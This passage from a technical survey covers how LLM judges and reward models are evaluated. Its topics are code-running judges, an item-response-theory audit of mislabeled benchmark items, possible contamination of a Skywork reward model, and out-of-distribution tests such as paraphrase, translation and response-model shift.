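Unit-test labels can't correct judges' bias in code completion, because they measure the criterion that judges already weight too heavily. A developer who wants a judge for a coding assistant therefore needs some human preference data as well as a benchmark such as CodeJudgeBench.

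### What running code adds

A judge that has trouble tracing a program could run it instead. In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained judges called TIR-Judge to do this. The judge writes reasoning and a short Python program, reads the program's output, and continues until it reaches a verdict.

During training, the judge received no reward for a wrong verdict. For a correct one, it received 1 if it followed the output format and any code ran without errors in at most three calls, and 0.1 otherwise. On safety and general helpfulness prompts, it could receive the full reward only without running code, which discouraged it from using code where there was nothing to compute.

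In one example from the TIR-Judge paper, a letter had to be entirely in capitals and contain the letter "O" at least 40 times. TIR-Judge wrote a program that counted 58 in the first response and 60 in the second. It also found that the second wasn't entirely in capitals, so it correctly chose the first. Qwen3-8B, TIR-Judge's base model, counted 23 and 20 without running code and chose the second.

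The table compares accuracy on pairs from three tests. The first two columns are the mathematics and programming parts of PPE's checkable half, and the third is CodeJudgeBench.

| Judge | PPE mathematics | PPE programming | CodeJudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80.2 | 57.8 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, able to run code | 85.2 | 54.3 | 54.9 |
| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B, trained to run code | 94.0 | 68.8 | 69.3 |
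| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.5 | 86.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, able to run code | 87.5 | 85.2 | 66.3 |
| RRM-32B, text only | 94.3 | 72.8 | 76.3 |

Simply letting a judge run code improved its scores on mathematics but lowered them on both coding tests, by amounts ranging from slight to substantial. The coding scores probably fell because the judge doesn't have the benchmark's hidden tests and must invent its own. For example, running `largest` on [3, 7, 2] gives the right result, which could make the judge more confident in a faulty program.

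Training raised TIR-Judge's scores above Qwen3-8B's by 13.8 points in mathematics, 11.0 in programming and 8.5 on CodeJudgeBench. Its largest gain, from 58.4% to 80.8%, was on PPE's instruction-following part, where a program can often check the constraint directly. Some of this improvement would have come from training even without running code, so Xu and colleagues trained another version on the same data that could not run code. The version with code was more accurate on reasoning and instruction following, while the text-only version was slightly better on RM-Bench's chat and safety domains.

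A larger judge can also make up for not running code. RRM-32B, which has four times as many parameters as TIR-Judge, matched it in mathematics and beat it on both coding tests using only written reasoning.

### Scores on the mathematics and coding subsets

RewardBench's Reasoning section was close to saturated by 2024, when the scalar model ArmoRM-Llama3-8B scored 97.3% on it. The section can still show whether training has improved a weak judge. In 2026, Su and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning judge on mathematics comparisons, and its score on the mathematics pairs rose from 86.6% to 96.4%.

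Other results from the same experiment raise doubts about what these scores measure. Training the judge only on safety comparisons raised its coding score from 86.8% to 93.8%, about the same as the 93.4% it reached after training on code. So part of the improvement probably came from a general skill, such as comparing two responses carefully and ending with a clear verdict, rather than from a better understanding of programs.

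Judges have more room to improve on the harder subsets. The table lists the highest scores among the judges tested by Tan, Malik, Xu and their colleagues.

| Subset | Highest score (%) | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench, mathematics | 87.5 | o3-mini, high reasoning effort |
| JudgeBench, coding | 100 | o3-mini, high reasoning effort |
| RewardBench 2, mathematics | 86.4 | TIR-Judge-Zero 4B |
| PPE, mathematics | 95.4 | RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distill-32B |
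| PPE, programming | 86.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| CodeJudgeBench | 76.3 | RRM-32B |

These judges all date from 2025 or earlier, so the best models of late 2026 probably score higher on most of these subsets. Small differences are unreliable on the smaller subsets. The 4-billion-parameter judge's score of 86.4% on the 183-prompt RewardBench 2 subset has a margin of error of about 5 points, and the 81.1% that Malik and colleagues originally reported for Gemini 2.5 Flash has a margin of about 6 points, so the smaller judge's lead could be due to chance. CodeJudgeBench is more useful for comparing strong judges because it is larger and its top score is lower than that of any other subset in the table.

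### Chat, mathematics and coding compared

Su and colleagues write that mathematics requires checking each logical step, and that code requires reasoning about what a program does and about its edge cases. Chat requires both knowledge and judgement about what the user wants.

| | Chat | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source of the label** | Human votes, a language model's grades, or a flaw inserted on purpose | A reference answer, or a majority answer with manual checks | Unit tests, or a bug inserted on purpose |
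| **What the label can miss** | Errors that voters or graders overlook | Wrong steps that lead to a right answer | Bugs on untested inputs, and poor readability |
| **Skill needed** | Recalling facts and weighing relevance, accuracy and style | Solving the problem or checking the steps | Finding an input that exposes a bug, then tracing or running the program |
| **Typical shortcut** | Length and formatting | Preferring brief, human-style solutions (in RewardBench) | Variable names and comments |
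| **Should written reasoning help?** | With constraints and checkable facts, but less with taste | Yes, though good scalar models come close | Yes, more than in the other two |

The last row is partly a judgement, because few experiments compare the same model with and without reasoning in all three domains. The JudgeBench results support it for mathematics and coding. The best scalar model got 47 of 56 mathematics pairs right and o3-mini got 49, while in coding they got 23 and 42 of 42 right. For chat, GPT-4o and a scalar model agreed with almost the same share of PPE's human votes. A reasoning judge's lead on coding pairs is therefore weak evidence that it will be better at chat.

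## Checking for wrong labels and contaminated models

Every labeling method described so far leaves some labels wrong, and the benchmarks are too large for most users to recheck item by item. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (May 2026), Sander Land and Daniel Bikel of the AI company Writer used statistics to look for these errors. They ran 114 models on 20,986 items and searched for labels that strong models reject more often than weak ones do.

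About 14,600 of the items come from RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The rest are multiple-choice questions from three science and mathematics tests. The models date from 2023 to 2026, and six are dedicated reward models. Land and Bikel left out models whose pattern of right and wrong answers closely matched another model's, because near-copies add little information.

They also set aside 1,822 items before the analysis. On 1,685 of these, every generative model gave the same answer, so there was no difference between strong and weak models to measure. On the other 137, the models' most common answer was invalid or tied with another.

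### Do stronger models agree with the label more, or less?

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it estimates students' abilities and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. Land and Bikel used a version with four parameters per item. The probability that model $m$ agrees with the label of item $i$ is

$$P(y_{im}=1) = c_i + (d_i - c_i)\,\sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m - b_i)\big)$$

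where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $y_{im}$ | 1 if the model agrees with the label, 0 if it doesn't |
| $\theta_m$ | The model's ability, scaled so that the average model is at about 0 and the standard deviation is about 1 |
| $b_i$ | The item's difficulty: the ability at which the curve is halfway between its two ends |
| $a_i$ | Discrimination: how sharply the curve changes around that point |
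| $c_i$ | The probability of agreement for very weak models, which may be guessing |
| $d_i$ | The probability of agreement for very strong models |

If an item's label is correct, $d_i$ should be close to 1, even if the item is so difficult that only the best models get it right. Very strong models should reject a wrong label, so $d_i$ should then be close to 0.

Land and Bikel first estimated the models' abilities from 16,300 items on which better models generally did better, so that suspicious items would not distort the scale. They then held the abilities fixed and fitted each item twice, once with $d_i$ forced to 1 and once with it forced to 0. Each time, they chose the values of $a_i$, $b_i$ and $c_i$ that made the models' answers as probable as possible. The item's score is the difference

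$$\Delta\ell_i = L_0 - L_1$$

where $L_0$ and $L_1$ measure how well the curves ending at 0 and at 1 fit the item. Each is the average logarithm of the probability that the curve gives to the models' actual answers. A positive score means that a curve falling to zero fits better, and the test flags the item.

Here is the calculation for five imaginary models and one item.

| Model | Ability | Agrees with the label? | Probability, flat curve | Probability, falling curve |
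|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | Yes | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| B | −1 | No | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| C | 0 | Yes | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| D | 1 | No | 0.40 | 0 |
| E | 2 | No | 0.40 | 0 |

If $d_i$ is 1, the curve can't fall as ability rises. The best it can do with these answers is to stay almost flat at 0.4, the overall rate of agreement. If $d_i$ is 0, the curve can start at two thirds and drop to zero between C and D. The two averages are

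$$\frac{2\ln 0.4 + 3\ln 0.6}{5} \approx -0.67 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{2\ln\frac{2}{3} + \ln\frac{1}{3}}{5} \approx -0.38$$

so $\Delta\ell$ is about 0.29, and the test flags the item.

Now suppose that only D and E had agreed with the label. The rate of agreement would still be 40%, but a rising curve would fit almost perfectly and $\Delta\ell$ would be about −0.67, so the item would look hard rather than mislabeled. Counting how many models reject a label is therefore a poor way to find errors.

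Five models are far too few for a real test. Land and Bikel repeated the analysis with fewer models. Precision among the 100 highest-ranked items was 98% with all 114 models, 97% with 57, and 71% with seven.

### How often the flags are right

Checking precision requires a second opinion on each label, which Land and Bikel got from GPT-5.4. It read each item along with up to three models' arguments for the label and up to three for the strongest alternative, then usually called the label correct, wrong or subjective. Among the 200 highest-ranked items, it called 95% of the labels wrong, not counting the items it considered subjective.

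The test flagged 874 items, or 5% of those it analysed. GPT-5.4 judged 81% of them wrong or subjective and the rest sound. It also judged about 3% of the unflagged items wrong or subjective, which means the test missed about 550. A subset's flagged share is therefore only a rough estimate of its error rate and could be too high or too low.

| Benchmark | Subset | Items analysed | Flagged | Share |
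|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Chat | 196 | 26 | 13% |
| | Chat Hard | 412 | 41 | 10% |
| | Safety | 398 | 15 | 4% |
| | Reasoning | 1,120 | 4 | under 1% |
| RewardBench 2 | Factuality | 380 | 37 | 10% |
| | Precise instruction following | 112 | 23 | 21% |
| | Mathematics | 147 | 13 | 9% |
| | Safety | 328 | 24 | 7% |
| | Focus | 406 | 42 | 10% |
| JudgeBench | Knowledge | 97 | 14 | 14% |
| | Reasoning | 66 | 3 | 5% |
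| | Mathematics | 41 | 3 | 7% |
| | Coding | 37 | 1 | 3% |

Land and Bikel treated each of RM-Bench's style comparisons as a separate item. The flagged shares are as follows.

| RM-Bench domain | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 15% | 13% | 32% |
| Code | 10% | 12% | 12% |
| Mathematics | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| Safety | 6% | 5% | 5% |

RewardBench and RM-Bench both take their programming problems from HumanEvalPack, but RewardBench's labels, which come from deliberate bugs, seem much more reliable than RM-Bench's, which come from unit tests.

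The 21% for precise instruction following probably overstates the errors there. Most models are bad at judging those constraints, so strong models may often be wrong on the same items. Only eight of the 23 flagged items scored above 0.05, the threshold above which Land and Bikel read every item themselves, compared with 374 of 596 in RM-Bench.

### Where the wrong labels come from

Many of the errors come from mechanical rules that decide which response is better. For each prompt, two of RM-Bench's three hard comparisons pair a concise chosen response with a detailed rejected one. One prompt asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. Condensing the chosen response removed the answer and left a single sentence that restates the task, but it is still labeled better than the rejected response, which contains a working program.

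This explains much of the 32%, and it makes a low score on the hard chat comparisons harder to interpret. A judge that prefers the longer response there may be biased toward length, or it may be marking down the short one because it is useless.

Unit tests are another mechanical rule. In one RM-Bench item, a JavaScript function should return two counts. The rejected version returns both, but the chosen version puts them in parentheses separated by a comma, which makes JavaScript return only the second.

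Other errors come from the datasets a benchmark draws on. A JudgeBench question asks how far a hawk's prey travels along a parabola before it hits the ground. The original textbook gives the correct answer, 209.1 metres. MMLU-Pro turned the problem into a ten-option question with 198.7 marked as correct, and JudgeBench copied that answer key. The chosen response gives 198.7 and the rejected response gives 202.7, so a judge gets credit for preferring one wrong answer to another.

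Some items have no best answer. For example, one prompt in RewardBench's Chat Hard section asks for an environmental charity's slogan. The chosen response is "Saving Our Planet, One Step at a Time", and the rejected one is "Preserving Nature's Symphony: Harmonizing for Wildlife Conservation". Land and Bikel note that pairs like this can still be useful for training, where noise averages out over many examples. In a benchmark, each such pair raises or lowers a model's score based on a matter of taste.

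The generative models unanimously rejected the label on 27 items. The statistical test did not include these items, so Land and Bikel read them separately. They judged 22 of the labels wrong and the other five subjective. One of the wrong labels is in RewardBench 2's mathematics subset, where Malik and colleagues had checked every item by hand.

### A reward model that agrees with the wrong labels

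Wrong labels can also help detect contamination, where a model has trained on a benchmark's items or close copies of them. If a model agrees with many wrong labels, it may have learned them in training, because a model that judges responses on their merits should reject most of them.

Most of the reward models in the audit behaved much like the other models on the flagged preference items. The exception was an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, which agreed with 78% of the flagged labels, compared with 38% for its peers.

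Land and Bikel do not treat this as proof. The Skywork model's training data come from public preference datasets, which overlap with the sources that benchmark makers use, so test items could have been included by accident. The model's developers may also have tuned their data and methods to the benchmarks without training on any test items. Or the model may have learned a rule similar to the one behind the labels. RM-Bench supplies about 70% of the flagged preference items, and a model trained to resist padding might prefer that benchmark's overly short responses without having seen them.

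The developers, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), say in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that they removed every training example that shared a run of 13 words or word pieces with a benchmark prompt. They later searched for runs as short as five, in the responses as well as the prompts, and had a language model review the matches. They report finding no further contamination. They do not appear to have replied publicly to the audit, and the March 2026 version of their paper predates it.

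As Zhilin Wang (2025) discusses in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, searching for shared runs of words misses paraphrased questions and can miss multiple-choice questions with their options in a different order. There is no way to check for contamination directly, because the developers have not released the training data. An earlier Skywork dataset was contaminated by an accidental overlap with RewardBench, and the developers released a corrected version.

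Ten months before the audit, Wang ran a separate test on JudgeBench's knowledge subset, where the prompts include an instruction to repeat the answer letter five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang deleted this instruction and the repeated letters. The responses still contained their answers, so the change should make little difference to a model that judges the content.

| Skywork reward model | Original accuracy | After deletion | Drop |
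|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B, 40M version | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B, standard version | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| v0.2, Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |
| v0.1, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 |

The developers trained the standard version on 26 million curated pairs. For the 40M version, which they call experimental, they added pairs that their filters had discarded, after reversing the labels. With the extra data, the model scored 5.8 points higher than the standard version on the original prompts but 3.2 points lower on the edited ones. This looks like overfitting to the format of JudgeBench's prompts, though the test covers only 154 pairs and one kind of edit. The audit doesn't make clear which of the two Llama versions it tested, so the two findings may apply to different models.

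The 40M version also holds the record score on RM-Bench, 96.0%. If every flagged label in the hard comparisons were wrong, a perfect judge would score only about 88% on those comparisons, counting the four domains equally. The 40M version scores 93.5% on them. The 88% figure is probably too low, since some flagged labels are sound and others are subjective, but it is a reason to doubt that the last few points on RM-Bench reflect better judgment. Until someone can inspect the training data, it would be unwise to choose this model based on its benchmark scores alone.

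### When strong models share a mistake

The audit relies on the assumption that stronger models are more likely to agree with a correct label. That assumption fails when weak models guess and strong models all choose the same plausible wrong answer, because agreement with the correct label then falls as ability rises, as it does when a label is wrong.

GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, shows how often this might happen. Land and Bikel treated all its labels as correct because experts wrote the questions and two other experts had to answer each one correctly. The test still flagged six of the 165 labels. In several of these cases, strong models had apparently chosen the same wrong option, which was designed to look right.

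GPT-5.4's role is a further weakness because it is also a strong model and may share the others' mistakes. Removing it from the panel of 114 hardly changed the ranking of items, so its own answers were not determining the result. But this check doesn't rule out mistakes that it shares with the remaining models. Land and Bikel found that GPT-5.4 had agreed with the label on one item about palindromes because it followed other models' incorrect counts.

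Expert review gives some independent support for the general approach. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) applied related statistics to nine other benchmarks. One of these statistics is the correlation between answering a question correctly and the total score, which should be positive. When experts read the flagged questions, up to 84% had evident flaws. None of the statistics caught every flaw, so a benchmark can pass these checks and still contain faulty questions.

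### Rescoring a judge

Land and Bikel have published their list of suspect items, with GPT-5.4's verdicts. A tester can start by reading the flagged items in the subsets that matter most for the intended use. The precise instruction following subset has only 23, which would take an hour or two to read.

The next step is to recompute the score without the items whose labels are clearly wrong or subjective, and report it next to the original score. The two scores can differ a lot. For example, the test flagged 112 of the 349 items in RM-Bench's hard chat comparisons. If a reader confirmed that all 112 labels were bad, the new score would be based on the remaining 237 items.

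| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the 112 flagged items | 38% | 78% |
| Agreement on the other 237 | 90% | 85% |
| Original score | 73.3% | 82.8% |
| Score without the flagged items | 90% | 85% |

Judge 2 leads by more than nine points on the original labels but trails by five on the remaining ones. Real corrections have also changed rankings. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after a revision dealt with the roughly 5% of questions that were invalid.

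It's best to read each flagged item before deleting it. The test selects items on which strong models disagree with the label, so removing them all favors judges that agree with those models, even where the label was right. Testers should also decide which items to remove before seeing the judges' verdicts on them. In RM-Bench, an error in the original pair affects all nine comparisons for that prompt, so a tester who finds an error in one comparison should check the other eight.

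Checking a benchmark that the audit didn't cover requires answers to each item from many models, but existing results may be enough. For RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, item-level results for 188 models are already public. With a large panel of models, ranking the items by how often the ten strongest models reject the label is simpler and works nearly as well. In the audit, 91.5% of the top 200 items in this ranking had wrong labels, again excluding subjective items.

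The confirmed errors can help check a new judge for contamination. If the judge agrees with the wrong labels far more often than other judges of similar accuracy do, the tester should find out what it was trained on and try edits like Wang's, which change the form of an item but not the right answer. Testing on items written after the judge's training data were collected is a stronger safeguard, because the judge can't have seen them.

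## Designing an out-of-distribution test for a judge

A judge can be almost perfect on held-out examples from its training dataset and still fail on other kinds of data. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues trained scalar reward models on part of RewardMATH. The models were right on 97.1% of pairs from the rest of RewardMATH but on only 50.5% of chat and coding pairs, about the same as guessing.

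A held-out split can't reveal that a judge relies on a superficial pattern in its training data, because the split contains the same pattern. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga et al., 2025) found such a pattern in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, where the chosen response always puts its final answer in a LaTeX box and the rejected one always puts it under an "# Answer" heading. A judge trained on half of these pairs could get the other half right just by looking for the box.

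In use, a judge also meets new questions and responses from newer models, including later versions of any policy it helps to train.

### Kinds of shift

A drop in accuracy is easier to explain if the test data differ from the training data in only one way. The table lists six differences that a tester can try to isolate.

| What changes | What stays the same | How to build the test |
|---|---|---|
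| Questions | Domain and the models that wrote the responses | Hold back whole questions, along with all their responses |
| Models that wrote the responses | Questions | Collect answers to the same questions from newer models |
| Domain | Kind of label, as far as possible | Train on mathematics with checked answers and test on code with unit tests |
| Wording and format | Meaning and correct verdict | Paraphrase or reformat both responses |
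| Language | Meaning and label | Translate the prompt and both responses |
| Standard of preference | Prompts and responses | Ask a different group of people to relabel the same pairs |

The standard of preference is the hardest to isolate, because two public datasets rarely contain the same responses. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested the scalar model INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B on several preference datasets. The model agreed with 80.8% of the labels in HelpSteer3 but only 59.7% in WPB, a set of preferences about writing. GPT-5's agreement fell by a similar amount, from 82.5% to 59.4%, so the drop may be due to harder comparisons or noisier labels in WPB rather than a difference in taste.

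A judge's accuracy can also drop sharply when the models that wrote the responses change. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges that decide whether a response is harmful. It reports that their accuracy depended heavily on which model had written the response, and that many judges were close to guessing. Averaging several judges didn't solve the problem.

### The shelf life of a fine-tuned judge

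*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests changes in questions and in response models separately. It treats the input to a pairwise judge as one question from a distribution $Q$ and two responses from a distribution $R$. Either distribution can change while the other stays fixed.

The main experiment used DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems with known answers. Nine language models answered each problem 20 times. They fell into two groups by success rate, with four weak models getting 17 to 26% of answers right and five strong models getting 42 to 50%. The strong models were generally newer, so the weak group represents the models available when a developer trains a judge, and the strong group represents those that come later.

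Each pair consists of a correct and an incorrect response from the same model, and the weak and strong datasets cover the same questions. Singh and colleagues used these pairs to train three base models as judges: Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 24B. GPT-4o supplied examples of written reasoning and verdicts. There were three training recipes:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) taught the judge to imitate the examples that reached the correct verdict.
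- DPO taught it to prefer those examples to ones that reached the wrong verdict.
- The third recipe combined the two.

None of the recipes used reinforcement learning, so the results may not apply to judges trained that way. The DPO judges here write their verdicts as text, unlike the implicit reward models described earlier.

Let $A_e(J_t)$ be the position-consistent accuracy of a judge trained on responses of type $t$ and tested on responses of type $e$, where each type is either weak ($w$) or strong ($s$). The test questions are new to the judge unless stated otherwise. The ranges below cover all three base models and all three recipes.

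| Metric | Definition | Result on DeepScaleR, in points |
|---|---|---|
| FutureProof | $A_s(J_w)-A_w(J_w)$ | −6.2 to −0.9 |
| RefreshAdvantage | $A_s(J_s)-A_s(J_w)$ | +0.3 to +7.6 |
| BackCompatibility | $A_w(J_s)-A_w(J_w)$ | −3.3 to +2.1 |
| CompatibilityShift | $A_w(J_s)-A_s(J_s)$ | −3.4 to +1.9 |
| QuestionGen | Accuracy on new questions minus accuracy on training questions | −10.2 to +0.6 |

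The scores for Mistral Small 24B with DPO show how the metrics work.

| Judge | Tested on weak models' responses | Tested on strong models' responses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 40.75 | 38.03 |
| Trained on weak models' responses | 68.56 | 65.36 |
| Trained on strong models' responses | 66.30 | 69.73 |

The judge trained on weak models' responses loses 3.20 points of accuracy when it evaluates strong models' responses instead, so its FutureProof score is −3.20. Retraining on strong models' responses raises accuracy on them by 4.37 points, which is the RefreshAdvantage.

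FutureProof was negative in all nine settings. Singh and colleagues conclude that current training methods don't produce judges that generalise reliably to newer, stronger models. But the strong models' pairs are also harder to judge. The untrained base models lost an average of 3.5 points on them (range 2.7 to 4.7), compared with 3.6 for the trained judges. Most of the loss may therefore come from harder pairs rather than a mismatch with the training data. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because two of the untrained models were already fairly close to the 25% expected from random guessing and had less room to fall.

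RefreshAdvantage is better evidence of a mismatch because it compares two judges on the same pairs. It was positive in all nine settings and averaged 4.1 points. The retrained judges lost an average of 1.1 points on weak models' responses, which suggests that strong models' responses aren't simply better training material. In eight of the nine settings, the retrained judges also did worse on weak models' pairs than on strong models' pairs, although the untrained models were more accurate on the weak ones.

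A developer can therefore usually replace the old judge with a retrained one with little downside. Singh and colleagues also tried an update that requires less training, in which a DPO judge trained on weak models' responses received one more pass of training on strong models' responses. In their table, the updated judges still scored 3.7 to 4.3 points below the fully retrained ones on strong models' responses, which doesn't support their claim that the update nearly removes the benefit of retraining from scratch. Full retraining used three passes, so a longer update might have narrowed the gap.

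New questions lowered accuracy the most. Of the 18 judges, 17 scored lower on them than on training questions, by up to 10.2 points. The untrained models' accuracy differed by at most 1.7 points between the two sets, so difficulty explains little of the gap. The training questions came with new responses, so the judges hadn't memorised the pairs. They may have learned the answers to the questions, which would be enough to pick the correct response. A team that splits its data by response pair instead of by question could therefore overstate its judge's accuracy by several points.

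Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with two of the base models on MMLU-Pro, where the questions depend more on knowledge. Retraining still helped, by 1.3 to 4.4 points. Scores fell by 1.2 to 4.5 points on new questions, but by only 0.1 to 1.8 points on strong models' responses. With 2,500 pairs in each test set, a difference between two sets can have a margin of error of almost 3 points, so none of the losses on strong models' responses is clear on its own.

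### Wording and format

A change of wording takes less work to test because the tester can reuse the original labels. Wu and colleagues applied 28 changes to items from RewardBench. Some keep the meaning exactly, such as adding spaces around punctuation. Others imitate noise in real inputs, such as typos and paraphrases. A third group targets one domain, for example by renaming variables in code. In the earlier item about two ocean animals, paraphrasing changes the wording of the prompt to two species "that inhabit the sea" and the chosen response to "Shark and dolphin."

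Among ten of the leading models on RewardBench, seven scalar and three generative, both types became less accurate when the test items were changed, and some did worse than guessing under the more adversarial changes. Swapping the two answer formats in the mathematics pairs lowered accuracy from over 95% to 73% in one case. The scalar model that was most accurate on the original items lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes, so the original ranking was also unreliable.

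Some drops are more worrying than others. One change adds the comment "# bad" to each line of the correct program and "# good" to each line of the faulty one. A judge should ignore these comments, but few real responses contain them. Typos and paraphrases are more realistic, though an automatic paraphrase may alter the meaning, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small number by hand.

They also trained a reward model to resist such changes. For each response $y$ with a human score $s$, they generated a paraphrase $\tilde y$ and minimised

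$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

The first term trains the model to predict the human score, and the second penalises it for scoring the paraphrase differently. The weight $\alpha$ was 10 in the main experiments.

| RewardBench section | Standard model: original items | Standard model: changed items | Paraphrase-trained model: original items | Paraphrase-trained model: changed items |
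|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

The standard model is better on the original items in every section, but the paraphrase-trained model is better on the changed items in every section except Safety. A developer who looked only at RewardBench would choose the standard model, which would probably be a mistake in this case. When Wu and colleagues used the two models to select a policy's responses or train on them, a language model judge preferred the results from the paraphrase-trained model in up to 59% of comparisons.

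### Other languages

A good translation changes nearly every word but keeps the meaning. Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) built *M-RewardBench* by translating RewardBench into 23 languages with Google Translate. People then checked the translations, and the team removed items with several errors or with ideas specific to English. The benchmark has 2,869 of these translated items per language and a separate set on judging translations.

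Generative judges scored about 3 points lower on average in other languages than in English, while scalar and DPO models scored more than 8 points lower. Averages across languages hide some larger failures. The scalar model URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B scored 79.8% in Spanish but 64.0% in Hebrew, while GPT-4 Turbo stayed between 81.9% and 85.2% in all 23 languages. On the Chat section, URM's accuracy fell by an average of 20.8 points, compared with 1.6 for GPT-4 Turbo.

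English scores still predict most of the ranking, with a correlation of 0.92 between English and multilingual results. Translation errors may explain some of the drop, since Gureja and colleagues found that better translations raised the scores. A developer who wants a judge for Hebrew should test it on prompts and responses originally written in Hebrew as well as on translated ones.

### Why DPO models depend on exact words

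Razin and colleagues offer an explanation for one kind of failure. They compared explicit reward models, which have an added output layer, with the implicit ones that DPO training produces. Both types started from the same language models and used the same data and loss.

Consider a simplified case in which every response is one token and training changes only the last layer. The training pair prefers "Yes" to "No", and the test pair is "Sure" against "Nope". The explicit model's reward is the inner product of a vector $u$ with $h$, the numbers with which the network represents the prompt and response. One training step changes the reward of a new response by

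$$\Delta r = \eta\, g\,\langle h_{\text{new}},\; h_{\text{chosen}}-h_{\text{rejected}}\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is a positive number. "Sure" means much the same as "Yes", so its representation is probably closer to that of "Yes" than to that of "No". Its reward therefore rises, although it never appeared in training.

The implicit model instead has a separate vector $U_v$ for each token $v$, and the log-probability of a token is

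$$\log \pi(v\mid x)=\langle U_v,h_x\rangle-\log\sum_{v'}e^{\langle U_{v'},h_x\rangle}$$

The loss depends on the difference between "Yes" and "No", in which the second term cancels, so training changes only the vectors for those two tokens. "Sure" and "Nope" keep their initial vectors. Their implicit rewards therefore stay equal however long training lasts, and the model can do no better than guess.

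With longer responses, implicit reward models can do worse than guessing. Raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of other words that could have stood in its place, including its synonyms. Razin and colleagues showed this using prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement. They trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer four handwritten responses that agree over four that disagree. Both types were perfect on those responses. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time.

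Results on ordinary datasets are less extreme. The table gives average accuracy for six base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The changed-wording tests for the models trained on UltraFeedback used paraphrases and translations into French and Spanish.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Same source | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| | Changed wording | 66.5 | 60.2 |
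| | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Same source | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

After training on RewardMATH, the implicit models fell to near chance on RewardBench's mathematics pairs, which have similar content but different wording. After training on UltraFeedback, they were less accurate than the explicit models on changed wording, but their accuracy started lower and fell by fewer points. They were more accurate than the explicit models on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the explanation to future work. Implicit models therefore generalise worse in some ways but not all.

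Razin and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that implicit models struggle because they must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. They trained both types of model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit models recognised 99.3% of them but could not produce any.

Dependence on exact words can't fully explain the losses on M-RewardBench, because the scalar models have explicit output layers and lost about as much as the DPO models. Their base models may represent some languages poorly, in which case similar meanings would not have similar representations.

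### When a public benchmark is not out-of-distribution

A public benchmark can be in-distribution for a judge even when nobody has copied the test set into the judge's training data. Developers often call such a benchmark out-of-distribution because they didn't train on it deliberately.

A judge's training data may contain the test's prompts. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) describes a search of common training sets for runs of seven or more words from RewardBench prompts. The search matched 800 RewardBench prompts in Preference 700K, a popular mixture of preference data, and 673 in the first version of Skywork's own dataset. RewardBench's maintainers suspected that Llama 3.1 405B, which had generated some of Skywork's data, had been trained on those prompts.

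Overlap between training data and a benchmark doesn't always raise the score. After the developers removed the main source of matches and retrained their 27-billion-parameter model, its RewardBench score rose slightly, from 93.8% to 94.3%. They suggest that the removed pairs judged preference by a different standard than RewardBench does. But the original model had seen the matching prompts in training, so its score didn't measure how well it handled new ones.

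A benchmark can also share a source with the training data without sharing any items. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) draws some of its benchmark's test items from the validation splits of HelpSteer and PKU-SafeRLHF. Using validation splits makes direct copying less likely, but the items are still in-distribution for a judge trained on either dataset.

Two separately collected datasets may also be very similar. *DRAFT* (2026) describes safety judges trained on ASSEBench, a set of records of AI agents' actions. The judges did well on another benchmark, R-Judge, but the paper attributes this to the two sets having similar records and risks. The judge trained by ordinary fine-tuning did much worse on a third set, AuraGen.

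The same benchmark can also be out-of-distribution in different ways for different judges. In the experiments by Razin and colleagues, RewardBench's mathematics pairs were a new domain for models trained on chat, but only a change of wording for models trained on RewardMATH.

### A test procedure

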